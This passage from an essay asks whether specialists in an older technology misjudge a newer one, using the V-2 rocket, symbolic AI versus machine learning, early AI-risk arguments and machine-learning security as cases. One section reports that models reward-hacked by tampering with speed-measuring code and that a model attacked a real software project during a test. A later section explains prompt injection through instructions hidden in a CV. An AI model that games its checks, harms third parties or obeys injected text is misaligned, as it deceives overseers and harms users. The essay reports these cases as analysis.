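Cherwell was right about the flying bomb. The V-1, a small pilotless aircraft, began to hit England in June 1944, nearly three months before the first V-2, and Walker considers it the more serious threat. It was also better value. The two weapons' warheads were about the same size but made up 46% of the V-1's weight and 8% of the V-2's. A V-1 carried up to 150 gallons of low-grade petrol, while each V-2 needed nine tons of alcohol and oxygen and lost at least two more tons of oxygen to evaporation. The V-2's advantage was that guns and fighters could not shoot it down, as they could a V-1.

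The rocket's poor value was weak evidence against its existence. In a report of August 1944, Jones concluded that the Germans had built it because no other weapon had "a comparable romantic appeal". Cherwell had wrongly assumed that they would choose their weapons by cost. The former Downing Street adviser Dominic Cummings quotes Jones's report in *People, ideas, machines VII*, his notes on Jones's memoir.

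### Lubbock's pump

Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert at the Asiatic Petroleum Company, did most to change the specialists' minds. The publisher of a forthcoming biography by his son Jules, *Isaac Lubbock* (Unicorn, 2027), credits him with inventing the first British liquid-fuel rocket in 1942 and using it to convince Churchill that the V-2 was real. The official history puts the turning point later. In the late summer of 1943 Lubbock visited the United States, where he saw engineers using a liquid fuel of nitric acid and aniline to help aircraft take off. More importantly, he learned that a pump could feed such a fuel into the combustion chamber, instead of the heavy bottles of compressed air that British designers had expected to need.

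Within days of his return, Lubbock had sketched a liquid-fuel rocket the size of the objects at Peenemünde. Charles Ellis, the Army's scientific adviser, said the information "completely altered the picture". Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee now agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry one to five tons 200 miles.

Crow, the eleventh, rejected those figures, but he accepted that a multi-stage rocket using familiar British methods might carry between one and ten tons for 130 miles, far enough to reach London. In his 1947 lecture he maintained that British wartime work on liquid fuels had made it possible to assess the German weapons. The official history, however, lists Britain's earlier neglect of liquid fuels among the experts' handicaps. If Unicorn's date is right, a British liquid-fuel rocket had existed for months before the experts allowed for the technology's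 capabilities in their estimates.

Lubbock's design persuaded most of the committee that the rocket was feasible, but did not correct their estimate of its weight. In November 1943 Sir Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, reported after meeting the scientists that a rocket of 60 to 70 tons with a ten-ton warhead was quite possible. The scientists still insisted that it would need a mortar or a first stage to get it moving, although the wide fins in the photographs would have made it hard to fit into a mortar.

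Jones's section arrived at the right weight after a test rocket crashed in Sweden in June 1944. The officers who examined the wreckage reported a pump that seemed to use the fuel itself as a lubricant. This reminded the section of a textbook method for liquefying gases, and they concluded that one of the fuels was liquid oxygen. They then went back through hundreds of reports from agents and prisoners and kept only the five that mentioned liquid oxygen, all of which gave low weights. Jones now estimated a weight of 12 tons, with a one-ton warhead.

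By his account, the experts were still saying that a rocket that light was impossible. When he gave his figures to a meeting on 10 August, most of those present did not believe him. The first V-2 landed in London on 8 September.

The best evidence in this episode for the strong version of the claim is that by the summer of 1944 Jones, a physicist with no career in rockets, was more accurate than the rocket specialists. The comparison is imperfect because Jones had spent years learning which intelligence reports to trust, and most of the story comes from him. In 1943, before there was wreckage to examine, he had judged the rocket's weight no better than they had. Cherwell, another physicist from outside the field, had done worse than most of the specialists on whether the rocket existed.

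### Jones's four cases

Jones ended his August 1944 report by dividing technical intelligence problems into four cases:

- Neither side makes the weapon work, so there is no problem.
- Both sides succeed, and a country's own experts can explain what to look for.
- The home side succeeds and the enemy fails. Intelligence officers then have to prove that something does not exist.
- The home side fails or never tries, and the enemy succeeds.

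The V-2 belonged to the last case. Jones wrote that people then tend to think that what they have not done must be "impossible or foolish". He added that the experts who examine such a weapon "are no longer experts but novices", and may guess more wildly than intelligence officers, who at least have closer contact with the enemy. In his 1947 lecture, Jones put this more mildly, describing the expert as a source who reports on the laws of nature. Like other sources, the expert can be wrong, so the final judgment should belong to someone who can compare the opinion with the rest of the evidence.

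From May 1943 the experts' estimates were all far too high, as one would expect from people who were picturing steel and cordite. "Novices" is not quite the right word for them, because a novice's guesses might have been too high or too low. The experts were also confident. Jones, writing in 1956, thought this was because scientists who fail at something are tempted to decide that nature forbids it. For example, British laboratories had spent eighteen years looking for materials that would detect longer infrared wavelengths, and had got no further than about 1.8 microns. In 1944 his section found that the Germans had reached 3.5 microns with lead sulphide, which the British had already tried. Jones's explanation fits the V-2 less well, because the British had hardly tried to build a large liquid-fuel rocket.

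Jones's warning has held up in other cases. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence* (Jones, 1993), he recalled that experts at Porton, the British chemical warfare establishment, dismissed reports of German nerve gas, probably because they did not know the chemicals. The CIA analyst Robert Clark, in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence Analysis*, also considers the last case the most dangerous. His example is the Soviet anti-ship missile. Some American analysts warned of it in the early 1960s, but others took the threat seriously only after it sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967.

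But experts in the newer technology also made this kind of mistake, misled by their own designs rather than by an older technology. British radar specialists saw that each German night-fighter station had two large dishes and concluded that the second was a spare, because that was British practice. One dish actually followed the bomber and the other the fighter. Clark reports that American missile experts delayed an accurate assessment of the Soviet SS-6 for years by insisting that the missile must follow American design methods.

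A background in the older technology did not always mislead. Frank Ewart Smith, the chief engineer at the Ministry of Supply's Fort Halstead site, had worked on plans for fuel and explosives production at the chemical company ICI. According to Stuckey's *Rocket man*, by the beginning of 1943 he was convinced that long-range rockets were possible and that the Germans were well on the way to building them. IMechE's *Uncovering the V-2 rocket* attributes his insight partly to what he had learned about explosives in industry. Jones himself said in 1993 that experts were usually very reliable.

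The German programme also began among artillery officers. In January 1932 Colonel Becker, the army's head of ballistics and munitions, reported that black powder was still the only practical rocket fuel. He was right at the time, since nobody had a liquid-fuel motor that could carry a useful warhead. But he let Walter Dornberger, an artillery captain who believed in liquid fuel, continue working on it. Dornberger's team launched the first fully successful V-2 ten years later.

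## Rule-based AI researchers and machine learning

Symbolic AI and machine learning competed for about half a century, whereas the V-2 settled the argument about liquid fuel in less than a year and a half. People on each side of AI made predictions about the other. In symbolic AI, the older technology, people write rules and logical representations for a program to follow. In machine learning, the newer one, a program adjusts itself to fit data.

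The usual account, that experts in symbolic AI kept underestimating machine learning, is largely true. But several of the famous sceptics knew the newer technology well, including John Pierce, a communications engineer who had never written rules for an AI program.

### Two ways to translate a sentence

Suppose a program has to translate the French sentence "L'avocat est mûr". *Avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and *mûr* means "ripe" or, of a person, "mature".

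A rule-based translation program looks up the words in a dictionary, finds the subject and verb with a hand-written grammar, and applies more rules to build an English sentence. To decide whether the French word "avocat" means "lawyer" or "avocado", it needs a rule about which nouns can be ripe. Someone has to write that rule, add an exception for mature lawyers because "mûr" means both "ripe" and "mature", and check that neither breaks an existing rule.

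The method that IBM researchers developed in the late 1980s starts from a large collection of texts that people have already translated, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Given a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that makes this product largest:

P(f | e) × P(e)

P(f | e) is the probability that someone translating e into French would produce f, and P(e) is the probability of e as a piece of English. P(f | e) may be the same for "the lawyer is ripe" and "the avocado is ripe", but the avocado sentence is far more probable English. The program estimates both factors from counts, without anyone having to tell it what an avocado is. Current language models replace the two factors with one large neural network, but they also learn from text.

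### *Perceptrons* and the XOR function

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify images. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert worked out mathematically what such machines could and could not do.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. The XOR function ("exclusive or") should give yes when exactly one input is 1. That requires four things:

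- Inputs 0 and 0, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- Inputs 1 and 0, answer yes: w₁ > θ
- Inputs 0 and 1, answer yes: w₂ > θ
- Inputs 1 and 1, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. But the last condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be at most θ, so no choice of weights works, however long the machine trains.

Adding a hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, removes the difficulty. Suppose unit A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 and unit B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The output unit then outputs 1 if A − B > 0.5.

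| x₁ | x₂ | A (at least one) | B (both) | A − B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The perceptrons in the book were a little more capable than the one above. They had a first layer of fixed detectors, each covering part of an image, and learned only the weights on those detectors. One detector for "both inputs are on" is enough to compute XOR, so the book's theorems concern larger problems of the same kind. For example, a perceptron cannot determine whether all the parts of a figure are connected if each detector covers only a small area. The proof starts with a long figure that is in separate pieces. Changing either end connects the pieces, but changing both ends disconnects them again. No detector covers both ends, so the perceptron can only add up the effects of the two changes.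 It therefore gets the figure with both changes wrong, for the same reason that a single unit fails at XOR.

These theorems remain true. Minsky and Papert's mistake was a guess about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, including a theorem that it would eventually find the right weights if any existed, to carry over to these networks. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" (quoted in Quotewise). O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". That is harsh, because they had presented it as an intuition. But in a 1971 report for funding agencies they wrote, without that qualification, that networks with a hidden layer could probably do "little more than can a low order perceptron". By then, according to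 the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, many readers had concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end.

In 1969, multilayer networks had no practical way to learn. When a perceptron's output is wrong, the error shows which way to adjust each weight, but training examples don't specify what a hidden unit's output should have been. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986, solves this by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the output errors. Gutierrez-Osuna's *Multi-layer perceptrons I* sets out the calculation, in which each hidden unit receives a share of every output error in proportion to the weight connecting them. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, but in practice the weights it finds have been good enough.

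Expertise in symbolic AI is therefore a doubtful explanation for the mistake. Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that he and Minsky "both knew perceptrons extremely well" and had worked on them for years before the book. If they carried over an assumption, it was that a network worth studying should come with a learning theorem, which they got from the perceptron. Papert also admitted to "some hostility" and said that the money going to neural networks had been part of their motive, which supports vested interest as an explanation.

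He was still unimpressed in 1988. A network trained by backpropagation had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn XOR, and he thought enthusiasts were exaggerating the power of the new methods. An expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, published that year, predicted that such training would fail on large problems because it would be slow and get stuck on poor solutions. That prediction was a clearer error than the guess of 1969, because by 1988 the method existed and the authors had examined it.

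In the short run, their pessimism did less harm than O'Toole's verdict suggests. Readers commenting on *The perceptron controversy*, an essay about the book, disagree about whether 1960s hardware could have trained a useful multilayer network. One of them estimates that training TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer in the world for most of the late 1960s, could do at most about three million operations a second, so it would have needed eleven weeks to train that one program.

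### Speech recognition and the linguists

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, published a letter called *Whither Speech Recognition?* He begins its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, by observing that the subject has glamour and funds but less glamorous results. Pierce argued that people hear only part of what others say and guess the rest, so a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. Furui (2015) writes in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that the letter contributed to Bell Labs stopping its own speech research for several years.

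Pierce was right when he wrote that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away", as it took about four more decades. His premise was also right, since a recognizer that ignores context does badly. AI researchers at Stanford conceded this in a reply they drafted that November, but they doubted that a machine needed all of a native speaker's knowledge. Someone giving orders to a computer, for instance, could sensibly say only a few things.

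IBM's speech group, which started work in 1972, found a cheap substitute for most of that knowledge. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes how the team he led used the same product of two probabilities as in the translation example, with a recorded sound in place of the French sentence. The second factor, the probability of the English, did the guessing. The team estimated it by counting how often each word followed the two words before it. Many perfectly good three-word sequences never occur in the training text, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero, so the team mixed in shorter sequences:

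P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Each f is a frequency in the training text, and the λs are weights that add up to 1.

The formula also answers an old objection. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion, and Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, says most experts in language processing and AI agreed. One reason was that nearly every sentence is new, so its past frequency is zero. The formula still gives a new sentence a usable probability. By 1984 IBM's system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in close to real time if the speaker paused between words.

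Older expertise helped Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl. Both had written doctoral theses on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels, and they immediately saw speech recognition as a noisy-channel problem. Claude Shannon had founded information theory at Bell Labs, where Pierce worked, so Pierce had easy access to the relevant mathematics.

Jelinek is best known for a joke about linguists. In the usual version, his team's speech recognizer gets better whenever he fires one. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* notes that the wording and date are uncertain and that Jelinek remembered saying something milder: "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up." He apparently gave a 1988 paper as the source, but Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, leaves open whether it was ever published.

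In Jelinek's 2009 account, nobody fired a linguist. IBM lent his group three linguists, who went back to their old department around the time the group moved on to natural speech. One of them, Stan Petrick, had told the team not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never did. Jelinek's team specialized in the new method, but they also overrated the old one. They were "sure" that a grammatical model would beat counting three-word sequences, so in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of parsed sentences from Lancaster University. They also hoped that knowing the parts of speech of the preceding words would improve the predictions, but it did not.

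The linguists' reaction to statistical translation was more hostile. On 1 March 1988 an anonymous reviewer for Coling, the computational linguistics conference, wrote that everyone had recognized the approach as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The blog post *Crude force of computers is not science* (2010) copies the review from Jelinek's speech. Coling still published the IBM team's paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), in that year's proceedings, though people often tell the story as if it had been rejected.

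The reviewer was wrong that the approach could not work, but rule-based translation stayed ahead for some time. Wilks (1994) reported in *Stone Soup and the French Room* that IBM's system had done better than many sceptics expected but had not equalled SYSTRAN, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. Google used SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007. So for almost twenty years after the review, a customer who took advice from experts in rule-based translation about which product to buy would often have done well.

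Some of those experts changed their minds easily. Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011) quotes Eugene Charniak, who trained in the logical tradition and became a leading statistical researcher, as saying that he and many others had taken a "false track". Church (2011), who had himself championed statistical methods, thought in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that his generation had won so completely that students no longer learned the objections of Pierce, Chomsky and Minsky. He saw the field swinging between rules and data every couple of decades and tentatively suggested that rules would return in the 2010s, but deep learning arrived instead.

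### "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, generalized from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first and then stops helping, and that someone later overtakes them with a general method that improves as computers get faster. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

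If Sutton is right, experts in the older technology would be wrong repeatedly for the same reason. They see correctly that adding knowledge improves the program this year, but they do not allow for how much cheaper computation will be in ten years.

Chess is an awkward example because IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, and search was one of symbolic AI's own methods. Sutton's lesson is about computation, which only partly overlaps with the contest between rules and learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people still supply knowledge, but in other places. Convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognizing images, have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The IBM group's speech recognizer also supports Brooks's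 argument, since it relied on a pronunciation dictionary and on what phoneticians knew about how neighbouring sounds affect each other.

Sutton also chose his cases from problems where general methods had already won. A computer engineer commenting on *The perceptron controversy* lists problems where they had not, such as avionics and factory controls, which still run on small specialized programs. Even Sutton cannot use his rule to decide which new systems are promising. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he was sceptical of large language models because they imitate human text and do not learn from their own experience.

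### Chomsky's and Marcus's predictions

In March 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the New York Times. They predicted that such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Current models interpret the sentence correctly and can explain its grammar.

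Another claim was that language models learn human languages and humanly impossible ones with equal ease, and so reveal nothing about how people learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in ways found in no human language, for example by shuffling the words or by putting a verb's ending four words after the verb, and trained small GPT-2 models on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the experiment with verb endings did not test the distinction linguists care most about, between rules that count words and rules that depend on phrase structure. The claim of equal ease therefore looks false as stated, but whether models learn structure-based rules more easily than counting rules is still an open question.

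Chomsky's defenders can fairly answer that he wanted to know what makes human language possible, not to forecast products. A system that needs trillions of words is a strange model of a child who hears perhaps a hundred million. His record is therefore much worse on what statistical models can do than on whether they explain human language. Anyone who took him as an authority on the models' capabilities because of his standing on human language was misled.

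Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants AI to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, has made more predictions and bet money on some. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, he argued that making models larger would not produce reliable reasoning or truthfulness. The title was wrong as a forecast, because AI kept improving substantially over the next four and a half years. But Marcus correctly predicted in December 2022 that GPT-4 would still make things up. He can also point out that later gains depended on more than size, because developers added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools such as code interpreters. In 2025 he argued that those tools vindicated his position because they are symbolic.

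In May 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2029. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he listed five things that AI would still be unable to do. Musk would win if AI could do three of them, but he did not take the bet. In December 2024 the policy researcher Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, accepted another version with ten tasks and a deadline at the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them, and he staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000.

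Neither deadline has passed, but the five original tasks now look very uneven:

- **Understanding a film, or a novel.** These were two separate tasks. Models can take in both and discuss them in detail. Whether they do so reliably enough would be for judges to decide.
- **Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.** This is Marcus's safest item. Google DeepMind (November 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, was still presenting a humanoid robot that packed car parts as a proof of concept.
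- **Writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert.** Length is no longer the obstacle. Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes porting about 535,000 lines in 11 days by supervising Claude. But Sumner is an expert, there was an existing program to copy, and "bug-free" is a standard that human programmers rarely meet.
- **Turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.** In 2022 this looked like one of the hardest. It is now probably the closest to falling, although "arbitrary" covers a great deal of mathematics.

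Brundage's list drops the cook and adds Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries. Marcus could therefore easily win the bet, even though progress since 2022 has been far faster than his article led readers to expect.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Marcus's best evidence comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for proofs. Its small core program, written by people, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. This kind of checking is a very pure form of symbolic AI's ideal of reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a proof that Lean had checked.

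Combining a language model with a proof checker is useful because the model can produce a thousand plausible arguments, most of which contain a mistake, and the checker rejects the faulty ones regardless of how many there are or how persuasive they sound. Developers can also use the checker's results as a training signal, because the checker is never wrong about whether a formal proof is valid.

Symbolic AI's founders, though, expected hand-written rules to find the proofs, whereas here the learned model generates the ideas and the rules only verify them. The checker is not always necessary, either. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 used formal methods to score 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the silver-medal standard. A year later its Gemini model scored 35, a gold-medal result, working entirely in ordinary language. When an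 OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. Marcus was right that symbolic tools would remain valuable, but he was too pessimistic about how well learned models would reason without them.

### Enthusiasts who expected too much

Specialists in the newer technology made large errors too, mostly about timing. IISc's *The Perceptron* describes how the US Navy presented Rosenblatt's machine as a thinking machine in 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, and that a version that could read and write would be ready in about a year for $100,000. The program the Navy had demonstrated learned, after fifty tries, to tell whether a mark was on the left or the right.

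Rosenblatt was correct that a machine could learn from examples and that networks of simple units would one day recognize faces and translate speech, but his timing was off by half a century. Even Minsky and Papert were forgiving of this kind of exaggeration. They wrote in *Perceptrons* that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims had, on balance, been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

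Hinton was wrong about the consequences of deep learning as well as the timing. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, saying it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Marcus opened his 2022 article with this forecast. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

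He knew more about neural networks than almost anyone, but for this forecast he needed to know about radiology. Radiologists not only read images but also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. A radiologist who said in 2016 that the job would survive the decade was right, even though they were judging AI from an adjacent field.

### Early theories of AI risk

Critics of AI-risk research make the same accusation against people who worry about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out many of their arguments before deep learning dominated the field. If they based their picture of AI on an older technology, their fears may be based on it too.

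Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes the most careful version of this case. He does not accuse MIRI of thinking that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values, though many readers thought he did. He separates three problems:

- An AI has to understand what people value.
- People need an explicit function, one they can inspect and use, that says how good any outcome is.
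- The AI has to care about that function and act on it.

Barnett argues that MIRI expected trouble with both obtaining the explicit function and making an AI care about it. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what users mean and, when asked whether an outcome is good, gives roughly the answer an ordinary person would. That is close to the function MIRI thought would be hard to obtain.

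Soares replied, in a passage Barnett quotes, that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what people value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". Others replied that a rough function is good enough only while nobody optimizes hard for it. A powerful system searching for the highest score will find the places where the function is wrong, so the function must be more precise for more powerful systems. Barnett thinks this sets a higher standard than MIRI's early essays did, because they described the problem as capturing an ordinary person's judgments.

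Barnett is more persuasive than his critics about the history. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised as a tagline someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believes that will assume there is no time to use a machine's grasp of language to make it safe. This looks like an assumption carried over from an era when programs handled language very badly. But MIRI had not imagined that programmers would write out all human values by hand. Its 2017 research agenda compared values with pictures of cats, which a machine can learn to recognize even though nobody can define them in rules.

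Recent evidence from current systems bears directly on whether the caring problem is also a relic. METR, which tests AI models, found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that measured its speed. When METR asked the model whether this was what the user wanted, it said no all ten times. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports something similar about Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked a real software project during a test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Telling it that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

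These models could identify what people wanted but did something else, and MIRI's defenders say they were always describing this gap. But the models do not much resemble Mickey's broom, which followed its instructions too literally, because o3 did not follow an intention that it could state correctly. The more likely cause is training that rewards a high score regardless of how the model gets it, which is a feature of the newer technology.

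There is also evidence that training can make models act on their knowledge of values. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test built from fictional dilemmas, although they had not been trained on similar cases. This gives Barnett's view some support, because the training worked by drawing on something the models already understood. However, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

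Barnett has since become more combative. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument that a critic can answer. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose business is automating work, so they also have a stake in the answer. The complaint applies less to the specific claims in Barnett's 2023 post. One of those claims, about how hard it would be to specify values, has held up badly, and the METR and AI Security Institute results are what someone worried about the caring problem would have expected.

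## Computer security experts and the security of machine learning

Unlike the symbolic AI researchers, computer security specialists do not face a rival method that is replacing their own. The change is in what they protect, which used to be software that people wrote line by line and now also includes models that people train. The specialists have mostly been right about how to test a defence, but some have expected the wrong kind of repair.

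### How security teams repair ordinary software

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software. It exploited an error in one line of code that let a stranger's message overflow the space set aside for it and run as part of the program. The following January Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix the security bugs it knew about. That work led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine for writing safer programs. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report that after Microsoft adopted it, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista.

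This kind of repair depends on how people write software. The web server had a specification, a statement of what it should do, so nobody disputed that running a stranger's message was a fault. The server was supposed to keep code, which the computer runs, separate from data, which it only stores or passes on. The fault was also confined to one line, so a programmer could correct it without changing the rest of the program and send the same correction to every customer.

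A trained model has no exact specification. Its developers can write that it should be helpful and refuse dangerous requests, but they cannot write a test that settles every case. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so when it misbehaves there is usually no single number to correct. Retraining may fix the problem but change something else. When users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in 2016, the company took it offline. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how to patch a vulnerable model or show that the patched one worked as well as before.

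### SQL injection and prompt injection

The missing boundary between code and data is easiest to see by comparing two attacks with similar names. Many websites store records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, an attacker can type text that the database processes as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, has a reliable fix called a parameterised query. The site sends a command with a blank in it, and the database interprets the command before filling the blank with the visitor's text, so the text cannot change what the command means. The fix works for every input, so programmers do not have to guess what an attacker might type.

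When a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, the software joins the recruiter's instructions and a candidate's CV into one text, and the model predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the CV contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to treat everything between them as data. This helps, but the markers are also text, and the model has learned to treat them as boundaries only most of the time. The database cannot ignore the separation between instructions and data.

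David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, noticed that many security professionals with experience of web applications assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post the centre published in December 2025, he calls the comparison dangerous. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

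Their mistake is a clear example of a carried-over assumption, but it was reasonable given what they had seen. SQL injection, the overflow behind Code Red and several other famous flaws all come from confusing data with instructions, and in each case engineers found a way to keep the two apart. However, the evidence that security professionals make this mistake is weak. David C was reporting his own conversations, and he adds that experienced web developers do not understand prompt injection well either. Nobody has compared the two groups with informed outsiders.

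The correction also came from within computer security. David C suggests treating a language model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can remove the confusion in ordinary software, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so its designer has to limit the damage the confusion can do.

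SQL injection also shows how long a known flaw can remain a serious problem. It was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attacks rare. SQL injection had a complete fix, so a problem without one could take even longer to bring under control.

### What security teams knew about machine learning

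For their 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person in small organisations. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28). Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that phishing and malware were the main threat and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

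Many analysts also expected the algorithms in popular machine learning toolkits to have been tested against attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this expectation came from experience with traditional software, where an analyst could assume that a company like Google had stress-tested any library it released. But even a well-tested toolkit with no ordinary bugs can produce a model that an attacker can fool, because the weakness is in what the model learned.

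Most of the other findings show that people lacked knowledge, not that old knowledge misled them. Specialists in machine learning did not do noticeably better. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarizes a study in which Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 of them and found that they had low awareness of security and privacy threats because making the product work came first. The analyst who ranked phishing above attacks on models was probably right for 2020. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, acknowledges that critics can fairly call many attack scenarios in the academic literature artificial.

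These figures are also too old to describe security teams today, and there is little to replace them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions. All 25 had used language models, but when the study began it was unclear whether such centres were using them at all. Of the six earlier studies it lists, four did not cover generative AI and the other two each looked at a single organisation. The 2026 study was also mainly about language models as a tool for the security team, rather than how to secure the models.

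### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Computer security had a better approach to testing than machine learning did. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security researchers apply the same rule to other defences. They assume that the attacker has studied the defence and will change tactics to get round it, which they call an adaptive attack. The fact that a defence stops a fixed list of known attacks is little evidence that it will stop a new one.

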